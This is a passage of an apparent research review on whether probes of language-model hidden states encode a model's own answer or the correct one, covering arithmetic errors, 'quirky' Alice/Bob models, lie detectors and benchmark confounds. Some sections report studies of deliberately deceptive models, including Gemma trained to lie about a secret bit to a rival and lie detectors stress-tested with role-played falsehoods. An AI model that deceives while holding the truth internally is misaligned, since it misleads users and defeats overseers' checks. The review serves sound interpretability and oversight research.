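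A wrong carry from the tens column would produce such mistakes, because it changes the hundreds digit by one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed up this work with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They found that wrong carries caused most of the model's mistakes when it added three ten-digit numbers. The wrong digit was usually one too high or one too low.

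Gemma's mistakes are therefore probably errors of size. A model that never carried would make errors of kind, because it would be following a different rule, but a model that gets 99% of these sums right must be able to carry. Using digits as labels partly offsets the weakness of near misses, because every mistake in the set changes the label. But if the correct digit is nearly always next to the model's digit, the correct answer is easier to predict than it seems. A probe can predict it by combining the model's digit with signs that the carry was too high or too low.

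### Does the state hold the right sum, or does the probe add?

Sun and colleagues recognised that their correct-answer probes might be adding the operands themselves. To test this, they trained one-hidden-layer probes to read the operands at layer 5, near the start of the network. These probes read the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, yet the correct-answer probes did well only in much deeper layers. The researchers argued that if the correct-answer probes were adding the operands, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable.

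This is a reasonable test. To find the hundreds digit, a probe doesn't even need to do the whole addition. Among all the sums in this range, adding the two hundreds digits and ignoring any carry gives the right answer 57% of the time, and using the tens digits as well raises this to 96%. From the accuracies at layer 5, a probe would read all four of those digits correctly about 82% of the time if its misreadings were independent. A probe that could add should therefore have scored close to 80% on ordinary sums at layer 5. (Sums that the model gets wrong may be harder, because they may be the ones where the carry is a close call.)

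However, the operand test shows only that the probes did not learn to add the digits as they are encoded at layer 5. Separate probes can read the six digits even if no single probe can combine them, especially after training on 560 examples. Later layers might encode the digits in a form that is easier to add, or do part of the addition so that the probe only has to finish it. Testing whether the operands are still readable in the last layers would help, as would training the same probe on the digits themselves, without hidden states, to find out whether 560 examples are enough to learn this addition.

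Two other results from the same experiment count against the idea that the probes did the whole addition. If each operand's value lay along a direction in the state, a weighted sum of the state's entries would also give their total, and the regression probe could have read the hundreds digit fairly well, but it failed at every layer. The circular probe succeeded, although it uses only two weight vectors and an angle and so has little capacity to learn addition.

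Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the correct sum, which the model fails to decode fully, than that the state holds a clean copy of it. This seems right, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest what the partial information might be.

### A state between two digits

Take the sum 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry from the right is 1. The last two digits of the three numbers add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, and the carry is the whole part of that number. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity, which they call the carry potential $\Phi$, with some noise, and then rounds it down. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

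$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The two terms cover carries that are too low and too high. Their best estimate of $\sigma$ for Qwen3-4B was about 0.05. With that value, a carry potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, while one of 1.96 does so about 21% of the time. The model's actual error rates followed this curve reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80.

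The hidden states are also consistent with this account. In the last layer, they form a cluster for each digit the model writes, and within each cluster they are grouped by the size of the carry. Wrong answers tend to lie between neighbouring clusters. In one group of sums, the researchers pushed states along the direction from one cluster to the next. Two wrong answers changed to the correct digit after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two secure right answers needed pushes of about 0.5 to change.

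If a state lies between the clusters for 4 and 5, but slightly closer to 5, the model writes 5 and an own-answer probe predicts 5. A correct-answer probe that has learned to detect uncertain carries may predict 4. Both digits can then be read from the state without it containing two finished answers.

Wen and colleagues' own-answer probe was 98.8% accurate and their correct-answer probe 94.9%. We can't use these figures to bound the probes' accuracy on items the model got wrong, because the researchers balanced each dataset for its probe's target and don't report the share of errors in it. A more revealing test replaced the model's digits with the readings of a correct-answer probe. This left 98% of the right digits unchanged but fixed only 32% of the mistakes, whereas in Gemma a probe returned the correct digit on 80% or more. The sums in this test were much longer, which may explain some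 of the difference. Another possible reason is that a probe trained mostly on right answers can learn to read the model's own digit instead.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the sum of the digits in the current column and another to read the carry, then added the two to correct the model's answer. This fixed 42% of the mistakes. Using the true carry instead of the probe's reading fixed 69%. The hidden states seem to encode the column sum fairly reliably and the carry much less reliably.

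Results from a much larger model give further reason to doubt that the hidden states usually contain the right sum when the model answers wrongly. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They read the states at the dots with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier states and needs no training. Both atomic numbers appeared whether or not the model answered correctly, but their sum appeared only when it did.

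In this situation, a trained probe could do an addition that the model had failed to do. But Brauer and colleagues counted a value as present only if it was the top number in the lens. They would not have counted a correct sum in second place, which is where we would expect it if the state lay between two answers.

### Correct facts behind wrong answers

The idea that models encode correct answers they don't give predates these arithmetic results. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 30 times, then used a correctness probe to pick the answer it rated most likely to be right. Choosing with the probe raised Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 points on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. The researchers concluded that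 a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The probe scored each answer from a state recorded *after* the model had written it, so each of the 30 answers had its own state. The state after a right answer differs from the state after a wrong one, but that doesn't show that a state leading to a wrong answer already contains the right one. The method also can't find a correct answer unless the model has produced it at least once.

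Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what type of mistake a model would make. The probes worked well for questions that drew more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These consistent mistakes were the hardest to recognise from the model's hidden states, though they are the most useful for testing an own-answer probe.

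Later work has both strengthened and narrowed the claim. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found that probes ranked answers to the same question better than the model's output probabilities did. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe separated right from wrong reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.955 on 100 problems. In one example, the model used 30 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 0.93. According to the paper's subtitle, the signal is diagnostic, not causal. On questions from ARC, a commonsense test, the paper's probes reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.69.

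Correctness probes may succeed partly by detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions beyond a baseline that included question difficulty, though they could still distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question. None of these probes outputs the right answer, so they can't show whether the state contains it.

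### Two answers or one uncertain one?

Even when a probe is right and the model is wrong, both may be using the same uncertain information in different ways. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, with those of linear probes on the models' last-layer states, using questions with two possible answers. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

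| Dataset | Model's own output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true-or-false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were always more accurate, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of this lead to better calibration. A well-calibrated predictor is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 80% when a statement is true and 60% when it is false. The model would always answer "true" and be right half the time. A probe that learned to set the threshold at 70% would be right every time, using only information already in the model's output.

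Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. In some, which they call confabulation, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In others, the probe did better on one group of questions and the model on another. They call a disagreement deception only when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and they don't claim that the model intended anything. Only these cases suggest that the hidden state encoded the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. They were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

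Training also affects the comparison, because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the models had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. The models are old and each experiment used a single prompt format, so the frequency of each kind of disagreement may differ with newer models or other prompts, but the distinction between confident and uncertain mistakes still applies.

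In Gemma's sums, too, a probe that reads the correct digit may be reading the model's second choice. This would happen if the model gave the digit 7 a probability of 50% and the correct digit, 6, a probability of 45%. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the correct digit was the second most probable one. If it nearly always was, the output probabilities alone would account for much of the correct-answer result. Errors are more interesting when the model gave the correct digit almost no probability and a probe could still read it.

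### A correct value that was also in the prompt

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* comes closest to such a test. Its simpler task assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, and then asks for KEY1. Filler text after each assignment repeats the competing word, "banana" in this example, 12 times, and Qwen2.5-3B often answers with that word. The harder task assigns several words to one key in turn and asks for the first. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct word from the state just before the answer. These are its accuracies on trials where the model chose the wrong word.

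| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe at the middle layer | Probe at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, several words | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, several words | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Every reading at the final layer is well above chance, which is about 2%. But the 73.9% comes from the best of four conditions, and the correct word was much harder to read in the other three. The correct word could also be read only late in the network. Replacing the output of some late attention layers with their output from an easier version of the prompt moved the model towards the correct word, which is consistent with those layers retrieving it.

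Calibration can't easily explain these results, because the model strongly favored its wrong answers. With two keys and 512 filler tokens, the best wrong word led the correct one by an average of 5.75 in the model's raw scores in one run, or odds of about 300 to 1. The probe could still read the correct word on 39% of the errors, so the final state must have contained information about that word that the model's choice did not reflect.

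But the word was also in the prompt, and the question in the two-key task was always about the first key. A probe that always reported the first word assigned would get the same score, even if nothing in the state marked that word as the answer. Asking about the second key in half of the trials would make this shortcut fail, and tests for copied inputs can address the problem more generally. The correct total never appears in the questions for Gemma's sums, so a probe can't copy it from there, though it may get the total by finishing the addition itself.

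## Should the errors be natural or built in?

A researcher who needs examples of a model's mistakes can collect its ordinary ones or train it to make mistakes by a known rule. Ordinary mistakes are scarce in capable models and tend to occur on hard questions, so a probe may succeed by detecting difficulty. Built-in mistakes can be as common as the researcher likes and can occur on questions as easy as 3 + 29, but the process that produces them may have little in common with how models usually go wrong.

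### Alice, Bob and the first digit

Mallen and Belrose built errors into a suite of models they call "quirky". Each prompt contains a statement and a name, and the model has to label the statement true or false. The expected label is the correct one if the name is Alice, but follows a fixed wrong rule if the name is Bob.

The first version of their paper covered only addition, where Bob's sum has a first digit one higher than the true sum. The current version has 12 datasets and 96 models. Five of the datasets are arithmetic and use the same first-digit rule. The others cover capitals, the hemispheres and populations of cities, book authors, science questions, the sentiment of product reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. Bob judges a review by whether it contains any of about 2,000 positive words, so he would misjudge a complaint that a product is "far from excellent".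 The researchers made the 96 models by fine-tuning eight open models, which have 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

They required Bob's answers to differ systematically from the correct ones, and excluded rules that merely negate the correct answers or add noise to them. The table gives an example of the problem with negation, assuming that each prompt names Bob and that the model follows his rule.

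| Statement | Alice's label | Bob's label | Own-answer probe should give | Correct-answer probe should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 29 = 32 | true | false | false | true |
| 3 + 29 = 42 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 + 29 = 37 | false | false | false | false |

If the prompts named Alice instead, both probes should give Alice's label.

When the proposed sum is 32 or 42, Bob's label is the opposite of Alice's, so a probe could match the model's answer by reading the correct label and flipping it. This fails for 37, which is false for both characters, because flipping gives "true" and the model answers "false". In the addition dataset, half of the statements were false for both characters, a quarter were true only for Alice and a quarter were true only for Bob. A probe that flipped the correct label would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.67 against Bob's labels, although it would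 score 1 on the statements where the two disagree. A probe for the model's own answer needs to be tested on all three types of statement.

### What the probes read, layer by layer

In their main experiments, Mallen and Belrose trained probes only on prompts that named Alice, where the correct label and the model's own answer are usually the same, and then applied them to prompts that named Bob. A probe's outputs on Bob's prompts show whether it has learned to detect the correct label or the model's own answer.

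They measured how well each probe recovered the correct answer with

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}} - A_{\text{Bob}}},$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC against the correct labels. $A_{\text{Alice}}$ and $A_{\text{Bob}}$ are the scores of the model's own output on prompts with each name, and $A_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's score on Bob's prompts. The model's output averaged 0.89 for Alice and 0.53 for Bob. The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. When the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best probe recovered 75%.

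The formula becomes unreliable when the model is nearly as truthful for Bob as for Alice, because its denominator is then small. On the capitals dataset, scores ranged from −7.01 to 1.10 across probes. To limit this, the researchers averaged the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the overall figure.

The 89% also comes from a probe that reads the states at words added to the prompt. The researchers appended "true" to one copy of the prompt and "false" to another, and the probe used the states at both words. When the same kind of probe instead read the last state before the answer, it recovered 81%.

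Early layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept giving the correct label when the prompt named Bob. In later layers, the probes that read the state before the answer often switched to the label the model was about to give. The figures above come from the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of its best margin over chance on its own type of question. That choice favours layers where probes follow the truth, but the later layers are more relevant to finding the model's own answer.

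*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found a similar switch in a game where a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival trials, so it almost always scored trials with a false answer of 1 above those with a false answer of 0. At earlier layers, it ranked trials by the true bit instead. Another probe, trained on both kinds of trial to predict the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, but its success shows that the true bit could still be read from the hidden state just before the model gave the false one.

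### Does the model work out the truth and then change it?

A model could follow Bob's addition rule by finding the true sum and raising its first digit. If so, the correct answer would be in the hidden states because the model uses it to produce the wrong one. But a model that makes an ordinary mistake, such as dropping a carry, might never compute the correct sum. Reading the correct answer from a quirky model's hidden states would then be weak evidence that the same can be done for ordinary mistakes.

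Mallen and Belrose found evidence against a version of this idea, which they call the Chameleon hypothesis. It holds that only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is represented in every context, and that the output is a modification of it. They trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts. In most middle layers, the probes still gave Bob's label even though the model was about to give Alice's. A quirky model therefore seems to compute both answers whichever name is in the prompt.

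This creates a different problem for own-answer probes. A probe that succeeds on Bob's prompts may have learned to detect Bob's verdict, which is present whether or not the model will output it. Researchers can check this by applying the same probe to Alice's prompts, where it should switch to Alice's labels only if it detects the model's own answer.

Bob's rule for reviews is to check for positive words, which the model can do without first working out whether the review is favourable. Yet the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on reviews, the same as on addition. The fact that a probe can read the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to produce the wrong one. Fine-tuning on both characters may teach the model to keep both answers available, which would make quirky models unusual in another way.

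### Following the rule too well

If a quirky model always follows Bob's rule, its own answer on Bob's prompts always matches the answer the rule prescribes, so no test on those prompts can show which of the two a probe reads. Jayabahu points out that his own experiments have this limitation. When the model never errs at the game, it gives the prescribed answer on every trial.

A highly accurate model poses the same problem. The informative cases are again the slips, here the times when the model is told to be Bob but doesn't give the answer Bob's rule requires. A researcher should let the model remain imperfect at Bob's rule and score the probe separately on these slips.

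Fine-tuning can also fail to build in the errors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on modified versions of the quirky datasets. Llama did not learn Bob's behaviour on science questions, hemispheres or authors, and Mistral did not learn it on modular addition or authors. The labels are not always balanced either. Over 99% of the easy science questions they used had "true" as the correct label, and over 99% of the hard ones had "false". Anyone who uses these models has to check their behaviour and the label distribution first.

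### The name as a giveaway

Johnston and colleagues studied anomaly detection, which here means learning what the model's activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flagging anything different. In the first version of their paper, Mallen and Belrose had separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC above 0.99. But every prompt in one group contained "Bob" and every prompt in the other contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 names for each role and tested detectors on names left out of their training data. Detection was then at least as hard as before on every dataset except modular addition, and in many cases much harder.

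The name confounds some types of probe more than others. If a researcher tests only statements on which Alice and Bob disagree, a correctness probe can predict from the name alone whether the model will be wrong. An own-answer probe can't predict from the name alone whether the model will output "true" or "false" for a particular statement, but it could from the name and the correct label together. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to report the correct label for Alice and flip it for Bob. A linear probe can't do this from the name and the label alone, because no weighted sum of the two produces the flip. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes for quirky models.

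von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same weakness in lie detectors, which are probes that should distinguish true statements by a model from false ones. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as a flat-earther, and compared its false answers with the true answers it gave as a helpful assistant. One existing probe had an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the flat-earther prompt, or whichever character's prompt applied, it fell to 0.438. This change did more than remove the clue in the prompt, since the true answers now also violated the model's instructions and had become unlikely responses. Still, some other probes lost almost nothing, so the drop was not inevitable.

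Different ways of producing falsehoods may also leave different traces in a model's hidden states. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed to generalise to ordinary factual statements. A probe trained on "expectation inverted" lying reached an AUROC of only about 0.28 on those statements. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them. These probes detect truth rather than a model's own answer, but the results suggest that a probe that works on one kind of induced error may not work on natural errors.

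### Hints in the prompt

A misleading hint produces errors without any fine-tuning. For example, the researcher asks how many of 240 apples are good if 60 are bad, and adds, "I think the answer is 300." If the model answers 300, the error has a known cause. The researcher can also ask the question without the hint, which keeps the correct answer and the difficulty the same.

The hint puts 300 in the input, so a probe that outputs 300 may be decoding the hint, and it would then do so even if the model were about to answer 180. Hints are lures that the researcher adds deliberately, so they need the same control as other lures, in this case a set of prompts where the model ignored an equally prominent hint.

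One test by von Klinski and colleagues shows how a false claim in the prompt can affect a probe. They told the model to play a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it whether to express the belief. They then measured how well existing lie detectors ranked true answers above false ones. Four probes were perfect or nearly so, but four others had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.79, and another ranked every false answer above every true one. The false belief in the prompt plausibly explains the low scores, though the last probe was also inverted on other data.

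Stating the correct answer in the prompt causes the same problem. Jayabahu's game includes the secret bit in the prompt, so his probe may have scored perfectly by reading a retained copy of it, as he acknowledges. He also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models he tested deceived reliably in that version.

A safer hint leads to the wrong answer without stating it. For the apples, it could be "remember to add the two numbers", though a flexible probe could still do the addition itself. Another option is a prompt that encourages careless answers. *HACK* (2025) describes one about two students who only need to pass a test. The prompt, which contains small deliberate errors, is meant to make models answer wrongly even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. It doesn't need to supply a wrong answer, but the researcher can't control which wrong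 answer the model gives. *HACK* acknowledges that its settings may not appear natural.

### Mistakes the model makes and mistakes it is handed

An easy way to get false answers is to write them into the model's response. A 2026 experiment compared such imposed answers with false answers that a model reached by itself. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to reason about whether a blog post's author was male or female and then commit to an answer. It was wrong on 29% of 400 posts. They made one training set from these wrong responses and another from correct responses in which they swapped only the final word, so the reasoning still supported the original answer. They also made matching sets of true answers.

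They then fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it on unrelated questions about topics censored in China. Training changed the model's behaviour, but false answers had nearly the same effect as true ones, whether the model had produced the falsehoods or the researchers had imposed them. The result was similar for Gemma 3 27B. These results don't show that natural and built-in errors are interchangeable for probing, because the experiments tested what models learn from false answers, not what their hidden states contain while giving such answers.

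Labels for an own-answer probe have to come from answers that the model generated, not from errors that a researcher built in. If the reasoning points to "female" and the researcher writes "male", the state before that word may well encode "female", since the model was going to write that. A probe that outputs "female" would then be marked wrong even though it had correctly identified the model's answer.

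The same experiment included a small test of natural errors. The researchers sampled 16 responses per post and kept 34 that were persuasive but false. A linear probe trained to predict the post author's true gender from the hidden state before the reasoning began was correct in 74% of these cases. With 34 cases the standard error is about 7.5 points, so this is above the 50% expected from guessing. The correct answer was therefore often readable before the model made a natural error. But the probe may have picked up clues about gender from the text that the model had not yet turned into an answer.

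### Testing on both kinds of error

Quirky models also make ordinary mistakes. In the first version of Mallen and Belrose's paper, the models' output had an average AUROC of 0.89 on Alice's hard additions, so they sometimes got these wrong without being trained to. A researcher could train an own-answer probe on Bob's built-in errors and on questions that the model answers correctly for Alice, then test it on the model's mistakes for Alice. The name in the prompt would not identify these mistakes, and the model would be the same in training and testing. If the probe succeeded, this would show that something it learned from the built-in errors carries over to natural ones.

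The test would be stronger if the model wrote a number instead of "true" or "false", because a probe could not then get the wrong answer by flipping the correct one. Bob's first-digit rule would no longer be suitable. For 3 + 29, a probe could read the correct sum, 32, and raise its first digit to get 42. It would be better to have Bob subtract and answer 26, which a probe could not work out from 32 alone.

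## Which benchmarks make good probing tasks?

A benchmark that measures ability well may still be a poor source of probing questions. An ability score depends only on whether each answer is right, while an own-answer probe also has to predict which wrong answer the model will give. The question format largely determines what those wrong answers look like and what else could reveal them.

| Format | Label for the model's own answer | Typical errors | Classes | Main shortcut |
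|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | A digit of the number it writes | A digit that is one too high or too low | Up to 10 per digit | The probe does the sum itself |
| Word problems | A digit of its final number, or the operation it used | Wrong operation, or a number copied from the question | Up to 10 per digit, or a few operations | Numbers in the question |
| Multiple choice | The option it chooses | A plausible wrong option | Usually 2 to 5 | The option's letter or text |
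| Short factual questions | The name or date it gives | A better-known answer of the same type | Hundreds, unless the questions share a short list of answers | Words closely associated with the question |
| Free choices | The word it chooses | None | As many as the researcher keeps | Clues in the prompt to the likely choice |

Arithmetic problems are easy to generate and have a reliable answer key, because a program can produce any number of sums and compute the correct answers. Their weakness is that wrong answers can be very similar to the correct ones. Most of Gemma's wrong sums probably came from a carrying error, which makes a digit off by one.

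In word problems the model has to choose an operation, so it can choose the wrong one. If it adds 60 to 240 instead of subtracting, its answer, 300, has a different hundreds digit from the correct answer, 180. If it answers 120, the hundreds digit is the same, so the question can't show whether a probe for that digit is predicting the model's answer or the correct one. A researcher could instead label each problem with the operation the model used, though this leaves only a few classes. The set would then need both addition problems in which the model subtracts and subtraction problems in which it adds. If every problem called for subtraction, "added" would always mean "wrong", and the own-answer probe would become a correctness probe.

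Models often answer short factual questions with a better-known but wrong answer of the same type, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. The wrong answer isn't in the question, but the word "Australia" may bring Sydney into the hidden state whatever the model is about to answer. To control for this, researchers can include other countries whose best-known city isn't the capital, but where the model answers correctly. Short factual questions also have many possible answers, and a probe can't learn a class for Sydney from one example. Researchers can choose questions that share a short list of answers, such as continents or months, or have the probe score several candidate answers to each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their correctness probe.

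Word problems with newly generated numbers seem the best of these three formats for distinguishing the model's own answer from the correct one. Their correct answers can be computed, the probe has few classes to predict, and the model's mistakes follow a rule.

### A worked case: six properties of a response

The first token of a response often determines the answer. The answer is then easy to predict with a probe on the last layer, because the model computes its next token from the same hidden state. To avoid this, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether the hidden states at the end of a prompt encode properties of the whole response, and required that the first token not determine the property.

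They illustrate the problem with prompts in French or English that ask for a yes-or-no answer in the same language. A probe could distinguish "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the prompt's language, without detecting whether the model will answer yes or no.

Dong and colleagues enforced their rule with prompts and filters. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to explain its choice in a short sentence before stating it. In the story task, they discarded responses that named an animal in the first two words. They used six tasks, each with two datasets.

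| Task | Datasets | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps, up to 8 |
| Character choice | TinyStories, ROCStories | One of four animals |
| Multiple choice | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | The letter of the chosen option |
| Answer confidence | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Right or wrong |
| Factual consistency | CREAK, FEVER | Right or wrong |

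Filters can't guarantee that the first token reveals nothing about how a response will end. For example, an explanation that opens with "Although" may tend to end differently from one that opens with "Because". Scoring the probe separately on responses that start with the same token would be a further check.

Only the character and multiple-choice tasks use the model's own answer as the label. The answer-confidence and factual-consistency tasks use correctness labels, even though the same responses could be labeled with the model's own answers. For example, when one model was asked what damage to the median nerve produces, it chose "winging of scapula" instead of the correct option, "ape thumb", and the answer-confidence label records only that it was wrong.

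The researchers tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They generated responses by greedy decoding and trained probes with one hidden layer. For length and steps, they measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across the four models, where 1 means the probe ranked all the responses correctly and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the true one.

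| Property and test set | Fine-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Length, same dataset (UltraChat) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.41–0.64 |
| Length, new dataset (AlpacaEval) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Steps, same dataset (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.82 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Steps, new dataset (MATH) | 0.47–0.66 | 0.50–0.66 |

Every model's correlation fell on the new dataset, so the probes had partly relied on patterns specific to the first. Dong and colleagues take the remaining correlation as a sign of general planning patterns. But it could also come from features of the prompts, since a request for an essay gets a long response in any dataset and a maths problem with many conditions takes many steps. Ruling this out would require training a similar probe on the text of the prompts and showing that it does worse.

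They also argue that the patterns reflect learned computation, not simple correlations, because the patterns build up across the layers. This is weak evidence, since deeper layers should also contain a better description of the question, including how long an answer it calls for. The figures also don't fully support their conclusion that fine-tuning strengthens the encoding of both length and steps, because every base model did at least as well as its fine-tuned version on MATH.

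In the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model on both the original and new datasets. Small probes were enough, with performance levelling off at about 32 hidden units for animals and options and about 8 for the two right-or-wrong tasks. The probes could also read the right-or-wrong label about equally well at all but the first few layers, as we would expect if they were detecting hard questions.

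Dong and colleagues also asked the models, in separate runs, to predict the length of their response or the animal they would choose. The base models did no better than chance, and the fine-tuned models did only slightly better, still much worse than the probes. The probes had the advantage of learning from many labelled responses, but the results suggest that asking a model what it will answer cannot replace probing.

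### Choosing an animal

In the character task, the model is given the first sentence of a story and must write a second that introduces a new animal. After "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable", one model introduced a chatty parrot. There is no correct animal, so a probe that predicts the parrot can't be detecting the correct answer. Every story can therefore help show whether the hidden states encode the model's own answer, whereas a factual benchmark can do this only on the few questions the model gets wrong.

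However, an expected answer can mislead a probe in the same way as a correct one. If a story begins at a pond, many writers would introduce a frog or a duck, so a probe could learn to predict frogs from ponds. Numerical forecasts had the same problem, because it was hard to distinguish the model's own forecast from a merely sensible one. The most informative stories are those in which the model makes an unexpected choice, such as an owl at the pond. These stories serve the same purpose as items the model answers incorrectly in other tasks.

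Word frequency is easier to deal with. Dong and colleagues kept only the four most frequent animals for each model and used equal numbers of each, so always guessing the same animal is right 25% of the time. This doesn't remove frequencies that depend on the setting, such as frogs being more common at ponds.

Prompts can contain more direct hints. The prompt for the base models included sample continuations with an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel. Since these were the same for every story, they can't help a probe predict which animal comes next in a particular one, though they may affect which four animals are most frequent. An animal in the story's first sentence is a bigger risk because it varies between stories. A simple control is to train a classifier on the words of the first sentence alone. If the classifier predicts the animal 50% of the time and the probe 55%, the probe could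 achieve most of its accuracy without detecting the model's choice.

Rhyme is a similar case, in which the model is free to choose a word but the previous line narrows the options. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. tested this by adding a vector to the model's hidden state at the end of the previous line. This could change the rhyme, for example to one in "-ight", and the same method could change the answer to a question, such as "whale". The words leading up to the rhyme or answer changed too, which is causal evidence of planning that better stories alone can't provide. They report such planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

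### Letters, habits and options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to label because the model's answer is a single letter. But a probe that predicts the letter may not have detected anything about the answer's content. If the model is about to write "B", the hidden state just before it must encode "B", regardless of what option B contains.

Models may also favour one letter when they are unsure. For example, a model might be unsure on 25% of five-option questions and always pick A on those. If it picks each letter equally often on the rest, A makes up 40% of its answers. A researcher can drop questions until the model's answers are evenly split between the letters, so that a constant guess is right only 20% of the time. But 62.5% of the remaining A answers still come from questions on which the model was unsure. A probe that detects only uncertainty could predict A when the model is unsure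 and B otherwise, and be right 32.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues put the two options in random order for each question and converted the chosen letter back into its content before labelling the hidden state. For a question about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, "(A)" could mean "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the next. Since the labels were "yes" and "no", a probe that read only the letter or relied on the model's bias towards A would do no better than chance.

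If a model always chooses A, it will answer "yes" whenever "yes" is listed first, so a probe can predict its answer from the order of the options in the prompt. To catch this, the researcher can ask each question in both orders and keep only the questions where the model picks the same content both times. If it picks the same letter both times, its answer depends on position.

Answer letters are easy to convert to the contents of the options when every question offers "yes" and "no". In CommonsenseQA the options vary by question, so most contents occur too rarely to form a class. Dong and colleagues therefore used the letters A to E as their classes. Researchers could instead write questions that share the same five options, such as five continents, or use a probe that takes the hidden state and the text of one option and estimates how likely the model is to choose it.

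Shuffling the options doesn't remove clues in their wording. One CommonsenseQA question says that Sammy wanted to go to where the people were, and asks where he might go. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. "Populated areas" nearly repeats the question, so a probe could pick it by matching words. On error items, a probe could similarly pick the wrong option from the text if that option looks attractive to almost any reader. The control is again a probe trained only on the text of the question and its options.

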